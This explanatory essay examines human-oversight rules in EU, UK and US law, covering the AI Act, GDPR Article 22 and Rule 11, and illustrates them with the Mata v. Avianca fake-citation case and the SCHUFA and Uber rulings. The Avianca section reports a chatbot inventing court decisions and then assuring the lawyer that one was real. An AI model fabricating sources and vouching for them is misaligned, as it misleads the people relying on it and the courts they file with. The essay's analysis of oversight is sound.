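# Human oversight requirements in AI law and what unchecked AI citations show about them

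## Background on oversight rules and unchecked AI citations

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person supervises an AI system or its output and can correct, reject or stop it. Many laws now rely on it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for the systems legislators consider riskiest, EU data protection law limits the decisions a computer may make about people on its own, and court rules hold lawyers responsible for what they file, whatever tool helped them write it. Each of these rules depends on a reviewer, the person whose job is to check an AI output before it takes effect. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

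Since 2023, lawyers, consultants and officials have repeatedly put their names to documents citing court decisions, studies and reports that an AI system made up. An unchecked AI citation is a reference that goes into a document without anyone confirming that the source exists and supports the claim. It leaves unusually clear evidence, because anyone can later look for the source, though it may seem trivial compared with a wrong diagnosis or a refused benefit. These public failures of review bear on a question common to all the mandates, which is whether requiring a person to be present is enough to secure a check, or whether the rule must also specify the person's competence, time and authority.

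### Why legislators require a reviewer

The simplest reason to require human oversight is that AI systems make mistakes that engineering does not remove. A model's accuracy can decay as the world changes, and it can fail in situations its developers never tested. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a layer of protection against the risk that remains after technical safeguards. The AI Act's oversight article likewise aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements (quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025).

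Rights are a separate concern, since a system can work as its makers intended and still treat someone unjustly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems now help decide who gets benefits, jobs and credit, sometimes without the applicants knowing. A caseworker can ask about undocumented hardship that an automated welfare system may have no way to record.

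Legislators also want somebody to be answerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a philosophical account of human control that includes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Without such a person, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

This last aim can conflict with the other two, because an organisation can name someone to blame for errors without ensuring that the person is able to catch them. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and so creates an illusion of control. The EDPS likewise warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for what their systems do. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, goes further. In a passage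 that *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes, Green calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can effectively oversee algorithmic decisions at all.

The mandates come in three kinds. Product rules govern how companies make, sell and use AI systems. Under the AI Act, the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign suitable people to do so. High-risk systems are those in the categories that face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Rules on automated decisions protect the people affected by them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Court rules on filings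 are much older than today's AI and mostly make the person who signs a filing responsible for it. In the US federal courts, a lawyer who presents a document under Rule 11 certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that the test under Article 22, read literally, is whether a human was present in the chain of decision, whereas the test under the AI Act is whether the human was effective. Rule 11 concerns conduct, specifically whether the signer made a reasonable inquiry.

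### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

People often describe all of this as keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the operator must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model. As a result, the phrase can mean almost any human involvement.

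Baum and Laux define the terms more precisely. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person monitors it and may step in to change or block them. An older and influential scale of automation puts a computer that carries out a suggestion only if the operator approves on a neighbouring level to one that gives the operator a short time to veto before it acts. Yet if the operator is inattentive, the first process stops while the second continues.

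Baum and Laux do not consider the gate the safer design. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgment is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a trained monitor with real power to intervene may protect people better. They reserve the term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role, which is narrower than common usage, but they accept that one person may hold both roles. A person who does both is badly placed to criticise the process because they help to run it.

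Either kind of reviewer is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgment. The EDPS cites work on aviation by the engineer Mary Cummings, who described how people ignore contrary information, or never look for it, once a computer has offered a solution they take to be correct. Time pressure can make this worse. The EDPS also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI system's suggested rating beside it. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

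### How a language model invents a source

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that training a model to do this favours fluent, plausible text over accurate text. When a user asks for a source, a model that isn't connected to a search tool composes text that reads like a source, without looking anything up.

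Citations are an especially bad fit for this process. A model easily learns their rigid format, but their content is close to arbitrary. No one could work out from the facts of a dispute with an airline that the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925 of a law report. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example with another arbitrary fact. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and it confidently produced three different titles, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

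Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of the way developers train and grade them. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of guessing correctly then scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Vempala (2025), in a talk on the same research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes giving errors a negative score. If an error loses *k* points, guessing raises the average score only when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must be greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

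Invented citations are hard to spot by eye because their parts are often genuine. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that manual inspection found surnames from the right field combined into teams that never wrote together, real journals paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase those of existing papers.

The rate of invented citations varies widely with the model, the subject and the date of the reference. *Hierarchical Memorization* reports Walters and Wilder's finding that 55% of citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, against 18% for its successor GPT-4. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of 13 models by Xu and colleagues that still found rates from 14% to 95%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews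 a study of mental health topics in which one model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders. In the tests in *GhostCite* (2026), about 28% of references dated 2000 were invented, rising to almost 99% of those dated 2025. Users are therefore most likely to get invented references on obscure or recent topics, where they are also least likely to notice them.

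A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist, while a misrepresented citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer claims it says. Searching a reliable database will usually expose a fabricated citation in minutes, but someone has to read the source to catch a misrepresented one.

### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known case of unchecked AI citations and one of the earliest. In June 2023, Judge Castel, a federal judge in New York, called the submission of fake cases an unprecedented circumstance and described in detail how it happened.

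Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers Schwartz wrote.

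The firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and from family, had never used it, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. It did so in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz quoted from excerpts and never had a full decision.

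LoDuca signed the resulting document on 1 March under penalty of perjury. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the authorities it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and later testified that he had thought the decisions might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." The court also searched for the cases, and on 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted. It attached copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions, attributed them to an unnamed "online database", and did not mention ChatGPT.

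ChatGPT invented six of the attached decisions. The most prominent, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It also contains both kinds of false citation. It relies on a nonexistent 2008 appeals court ruling, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which shares its name with a real 1996 Supreme Court case on another question. It also attributes a passage to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision, that does not appear there. Castel found that all but two of the real authorities in the 1 March filing failed to support the point for which the lawyers cited them, and that one of the remaining two supported it only in part.

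On 25 May, after the court had threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted that he had used ChatGPT. He produced screenshots in which he asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was a real case and it answered that it was, and he gave conflicting accounts of why he had asked. He also said that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but conceded under questioning that he had relied on it for the research itself.

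Castel found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Because the court had raised the matter itself, it could impose sanctions only for subjective bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, had sworn to an affidavit without a basis for it, and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had known facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, had avoided confirming it, and had misled the court about his research. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly, and to send the ruling to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He did not order an apology because he considered a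 compelled apology insincere.

LoDuca was a human in the loop in the strict sense, since Schwartz could not file in that court without him. He could have refused to sign, and the court had granted extra time before each filing, so he did not obviously lack authority or time. A lack of competence partly explains what Schwartz did, since he was working outside his field and did not know that a chatbot could invent a case. But he did know how to look up a case, and when he searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, he still trusted the chatbot over his own search, which is a clear example of automation bias. LoDuca's failure seems different. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and opened none of the cited cases, and a course on the weaknesses of chatbots might not have changed that.

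## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

Rule 11 let Judge Castel examine what LoDuca had done before signing. The AI Act mostly regulates earlier steps, such as how high-risk systems are designed and who is chosen to oversee them. It has very few rules about what those people must do with any particular output. The EU postponed the oversight duties in July 2026, and the first will apply from 2 December 2027.

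### Article 14

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines that phrase as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). If a provider's instructions tell caseworkers to check every recommendation, and the caseworkers predictably stop checking after a month, that is arguably foreseeable misuse, and the provider would have to plan for it.

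Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that hides the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded their own view. The deployer carries out others, such as having a second official recheck a sample of cases. The provider identifies both kinds before the system goes on the market or into service.

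Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of the possibility of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
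- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The EU AI Act's oversight requirements are specific by international standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but vaguer ones.

All five items are abilities, though, and nothing in paragraph 4 obliges the reviewer to check an output. A provider could therefore satisfy the paragraph even if the reviewer never used any of these abilities. LoDuca had something very like the fourth ability, since he could have declined to sign.

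Paragraph 5 is different because it requires an actual check. It covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An inspector could test compliance with much of this rule by finding out who confirmed the match and whether they did so independently. But the Act does not define what verifying a match involves, so the two people might each only glance at the same pair of photographs. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

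### What deployers must do, and what the text leaves open

The deployer's main oversight duty is in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the same wording from the consolidated text of July 2026, so the amendments did not change it. Other paragraphs of Article 26 require deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that, even when used as instructed, it may present a risk as defined in Article 79.

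Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. Authority is the easiest to define, because Article 14(4) lists what the reviewer must be able to do, including reversing an output and stopping the system. An employer who disciplines staff for overriding the system has not given them that authority. Competence is vaguer, and organisations may be tempted to rely on documents to prove it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

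Neither article specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case or how many cases one person may handle. The only periods in Article 26 are for other matters, such as the six months for keeping logs and the 48-hour limit for authorising certain police searches. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no error rate, no proportion of faulty outputs that reviewers must catch, and no test of whether oversight is effective.

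A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. This seems a natural reading because training and authority are of little use to a reviewer who has twenty seconds per case. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures, and a deployer accused of overloading its reviewers would presumably rely on that freedom.

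The provider's instructions for use could be a firmer basis for limiting caseloads. If they set a maximum caseload as an oversight measure, the deployer's duty to follow the instructions would make that limit binding. But providers often market these systems as a way to save labour, so they have little commercial reason to include such a limit.

### Automation bias and the limits of awareness

The AI Act's duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is unusual in a statute. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias (a systematic error in human judgment). Automation bias is the only one the AI Act mentions, and they found little in the Act's legislative history to explain the choice.

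Laux and Ruschemeier's first criticism is that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. Psychological research links automation bias to interface design, tiredness, training, workload, task complexity and whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and many of the other factors. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Articles 14 and 26(2) can plausibly be read together to require deployers to enable awareness too, as far as they control the causes.

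The focus on awareness is narrow because it leaves out measures such as a lighter caseload, which may make automation bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one to notify, which they could meet with a warning in the manual.

The duty is also hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it only had to make awareness of automation bias possible. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and this requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the warnings worked. On their reading, automation bias among reviewers could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

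Someone would then have to prove that the bias had occurred. A single bad decision rarely proves it, since a reviewer can think hard about a wrong output and still agree with it. Researchers usually need many decisions to show the bias, often from an experiment, and recreating a workplace for an experiment afterward would probably cost too much.

It may be unclear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which an AI system selects candidates for interview. The provider treats the result as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably judge the process fair, and EU discrimination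 law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. If they let the result stand, an investigator could not tell from the figures whether they had exercised judgment or deferred to the machine.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect such cases to depend on expert testimony about the conditions of oversight. An expert might look at what the reviewers had been told, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. This seems right, but if the best available evidence concerns working conditions, legislators could write a simpler rule that regulates those conditions directly and doesn't depend on the reviewer's state of mind.

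Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, ideally for deployers as well as providers. They suggest that a standard might include a checklist verified by psychologists. They would also include other biases, because reviewers who learn to distrust a system may start rejecting correct outputs, which harms the deployer and the people affected. They preferred standards to new legislation partly because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Legislators did amend it within a year, but left the duty on automation bias unchanged.

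### The 2026 amendments

The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses are listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which are built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act's original general application date was 2 August 2026.

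The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards and other compliance tools became available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates. Article 14 will therefore apply on schedule even if nobody has finished a standard explaining what effective oversight involves.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if it is substantially modified afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit how several articles, including Article 14, apply to products where other EU product law gives equivalent or better protection.

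The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Unlike the oversight articles, Article 4 covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. Cabral (2025), writing before the amendment, distinguished Article 4's general training duty from Article 26(2), which requires that people with the necessary competence oversee high-risk systems.

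The earlier text, given in Better Regulation's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the article states that they need not guarantee a particular level in any individual. The Commission had proposed removing the direct duty, but Parliament resisted.

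*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Article 4 duty covers organisations that use chatbots but does not require standardised training or a certificate. The regulator still recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. An organisation can therefore comply by offering sensible training, even if some of the people who attend still cannot recognise a bad output.

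### Guidelines and standards

The two kinds of document meant to make the high-risk rules more precise are both unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May and explain, with examples, which systems count as high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, and the firm expects a final version before the high-risk duties begin. The guidelines still appear to be in draft.

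The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not settle what effective oversight means. Their general principles leave the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. These draft guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Technical standards could matter more. When a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) then announced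 a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared.

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute (DIN) published it on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes several subjects that Article 14 omits. The draft has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", and another on the competence of people who review biometric matches.

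This list is promising because it covers time and workload. But a clause on overload does not necessarily limit anyone's caseload, and DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard may therefore influence what providers tell deployers without directly governing how deployers staff the work.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has issued practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the standards are ready. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request on 27 November for more openness in how the standards are developed.

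### A lawyer's brief, a consultant's report and a judge's research tool

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so most documents containing unchecked AI citations probably fall outside it. A lawyer's brief is the clearest example, because point 8 of Annex III, which covers the administration of justice, is limited to systems intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" (text from SpringLex). Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude lawyers' systems for this reason. Even if Schwartz had practised in Paris after December 2027, Article 14 would not have applied to his use of ChatGPT. Article 4 would have required his firm to support his AI literacy. That support might have taught him that chatbots invent cases, but Article 4 would not have required anyone to check that a case existed.

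A consultant's report to a government would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk rules as well. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The test is whether the AI system's intended purpose matches a specific use on the list, even if the report concerns one of these areas. The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Using a general writing assistant to write about benefits does not change its intended purpose. The high-risk rules would be much more likely to apply if a consultancy supplied a ministry with software for assessing individual claimants.

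According to Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines treat human involvement, such as having a person sign off the result, as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose. Systems that do only minor or preparatory work can be exempt, and providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a human decision may still dominate it through automation bias. If a provider wrongly claims an exemption, the safeguards in Article 14 are never applied.

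A judge's research tool may be covered, depending on what it does. The European Commission gives these examples on its AI Act help site:

| Tool for a court | Treatment in the Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment after analysing the facts and the law | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts, finds relevant laws and precedents, and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches a database by keyword or general area of law | Not high-risk |
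| Searches a public case-law database in ordinary language and summarises the decisions | Performs only narrow procedural tasks |
| Improves the style of a judgment without changing its content | Exempt at most |

The summarising tool is worrying because it could attribute a ruling to a real decision that contains no such ruling, and a judge who relied on the summary would misrepresent the decision when citing it. Yet the Commission regards the tool's tasks as narrow and procedural, which is one of the grounds for exemption.

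The Act is also harder to apply when a judge privately consults a general chatbot, because the chatbot's provider probably did not intend it for judicial work. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can count as its provider, so a court that formally adopted a chatbot for legal research might take on the provider's duties. It is less clear how this would apply to a judge acting alone.

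Even if a tool is plainly high-risk, the duties may not apply to it for some time. If a court's research system is on the market before 2 December 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it, Article 14 may not apply to it until August 2030, judging by the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

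## When a human counts as having taken part in an automated decision

The AI Act's oversight duties are still a year away, but EU law already has a test of human involvement for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts the decisions an organisation can make without a human reviewer, rather than requiring it to appoint one as Article 14 of the AI Act does. This gives organisations a reason to ask how little a person can do and still count as having taken part in the decision.

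### The word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which holds even if the person affected never invokes it.

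An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side, and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people facing these decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

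These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency with 10,000 applications to decide would need about 28 hours of staff time to look at each one for ten seconds, and nearly 1,700 hours to review each one for ten minutes. If the ten-second look is enough to take the decisions outside Article 22, the agency avoids both the prohibition and the duties attached to the exceptions. The applicant may also be worse off than if nobody had opened the file, because someone refused by a machine alone can usually insist that a human reconsider, but Article 22 gives no such right to someone whose refusal a human has nominally approved.

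In their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, European regulators warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result does not count as having taken part. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises the requirements for a reviewer, who must know enough to assess all the relevant data and have the power to reject the machine's decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a set of Leiden University slides, quotes the guidelines' example, in which a decision is no longer "solely" automated if a human reviews the process and takes other factors into account.

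The guidelines also advise organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage. This record is useful, but an impact assessment describes a process in advance, so it can't show what happened to a particular file. The guidelines don't bind courts, so much depends on how judges have interpreted the article.

### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

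SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that people will pay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. When she asked how the company had scored her, it described its method in broad terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

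If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant would have struggled to get an explanation of her score from either company. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR in this way. It held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was too low.

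The Court did not need to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's application, because it treated the score produced by software as the decision. On this reasoning, an organisation gains nothing by adding a clerk after the score has already settled the outcome, even if the clerk sincerely believes they are deciding.

"Strongly" is a matter of degree, and the judgment gives no percentage. It does suggest comparing the scores with the outcomes, which an investigator can do without knowing what any reviewer was thinking. But the comparison can't show why a lender agreed with the scores. A lender might agree with a score 98% of the time because its staff have stopped thinking or because the score is very good. That distinction matters less under SCHUFA, which looks at the score's effect on the applicant.

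It is less clear how far the ruling applies to a tool that an organisation runs for itself. The Court's concern about circumvention involved three parties, where the one making the final decision could not explain the score. An agency that runs its own software cannot use that excuse. The Court's broad reading of "decision" might still cover the software's recommendation, but the judgment does not settle this.

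### The Uber drivers

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber argued in the first-instance case that an internal "Operational Risk team" had made these decisions. The lower court accepted that humans had been sufficiently involved, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that software applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. On paper, this duty to look beyond the output comes close to meeting the regulators' test.

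Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that the team in Kraków investigated each case manually, but Uber gave no examples or figures for staff speaking to a driver after the initial block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court therefore found no sign that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of Jacob Turner, who advised the drivers' lawyer.

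The fourth driver lost on this point because it was undisputed that someone had interviewed him before Uber closed his account. The interview made real human intervention plausible enough for the court. It is an imperfect sign, because an employee can hold an interview with their mind made up, and careful reviewers can reach a sound decision from documents alone. But Uber could show that the interview had happened, while for the other three drivers it had only a description of how its process was supposed to work. That difference is probably the most useful lesson of the case for anyone drafting an oversight mandate.

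In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. Uber disputes this, saying in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it never automated permanent deactivations. It will appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In a separate collective action, described in a Dutch court document published by Rechtspraak, the claimants argue that Uber's automated setting of drivers' pay and allocation of rides also breach Article 22.

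In its draft guidance of March 2025, as PPC Land describes it, the Dutch authority says that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. This is better than testing only whether reviewers have that power, but it is hard to enforce because an inspector first has to identify cases in which the reviewer should have overruled the algorithm.

### A proposed change to Article 22

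Article 22 remains in force as it stood in 2018. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending it (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). This bill is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties. It would recast the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

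Member states seem to have resisted the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the Council's first compromise text no longer included it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describe that position, but they concentrate on personal data, AI training and cookies and do not mention Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, so the Commission's wording could still return.

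Neither version would define human involvement. A wider contract exception might weaken the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but only because it would make it easier to have no reviewer.

### Later wordings in Britain and North America

The UK inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

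The Act adopts the regulators' idea but leaves "meaningful" undefined, although ministers can make regulations saying which cases qualify. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter rule survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, a nominal reviewer now lets an organisation avoid offering these safeguards, whereas before it could also let the organisation avoid a ban.

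Under the Information Commissioner's long-standing guidance on AI, reviewers must play an active part, weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance thus treats routine agreement as a reason to ask for evidence of assessment, which seems sensible because a system may simply be right most of the time.

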